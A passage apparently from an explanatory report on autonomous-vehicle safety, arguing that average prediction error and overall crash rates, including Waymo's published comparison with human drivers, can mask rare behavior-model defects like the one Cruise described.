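Average accuracy can hide poor predictions of rare behavior. Suppose a model's forecasts are off by 1 meter in 99.9 percent of scenes and by 8 meters in the rest. If more data reduces the 1-meter error to 0.9 meters but leaves the 8-meter error unchanged, the average error falls from 1.007 to 0.907 meters, or about 10 percent, although the model predicts the unusual scenes no better. Engineers therefore need to measure rare behavior separately, which again requires them to decide what counts as rare and to find enough examples.

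### How much do these gaps matter overall?

Driverless cars can have gaps in their behavior models and still have a good overall safety record. In a peer-reviewed comparison published in 2025, Waymo's researchers estimated that over 56.7 million miles, its driverless cars had 92 percent fewer crashes with injured pedestrians and 82 percent fewer with injured cyclists than human drivers would have had in the same areas. Waymo has an interest in the result, and the human figures are estimates because police records miss some crashes, but those problems alone can't easily explain such a large difference.

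An overall rate combines thousands of situations. Suppose an automated fleet injured eight pedestrians over a distance in which human drivers would have injured 100. The fleet clearly did better, but a single gap could have caused all eight injuries. The total doesn't show whether one did, or whether a cheap fix would have prevented them.

A good safety record is also weak evidence against a gap that rarely causes serious collisions. If a fleet had a defect that caused them as rarely as Cruise estimated its own did, it would have between 0.6 and 6 on average over 56.7 million miles. At the lower rate, it would have a 57 percent chance of having none.

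A defect that risks serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles adds substantially to a car's total risk, even though most collisions of the kind Cruise described would probably not be fatal. For comparison, Sumwalt put the number of people killed on US roads in 2018 at 36,560, or roughly one death per 90 million miles. A company could not make its cars ten times as safe as human drivers if they had many such defects.

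The overall crash rate is most useful for deciding whether a fleet should be on the road. If the fleet prevents far more injuries than its gaps cause, removing it because of one strange crash could do more harm than good. But the rate doesn't show whether the company should have found and fixed a particular gap. That depends on how easy the gap was to find and what the fix would have cost.
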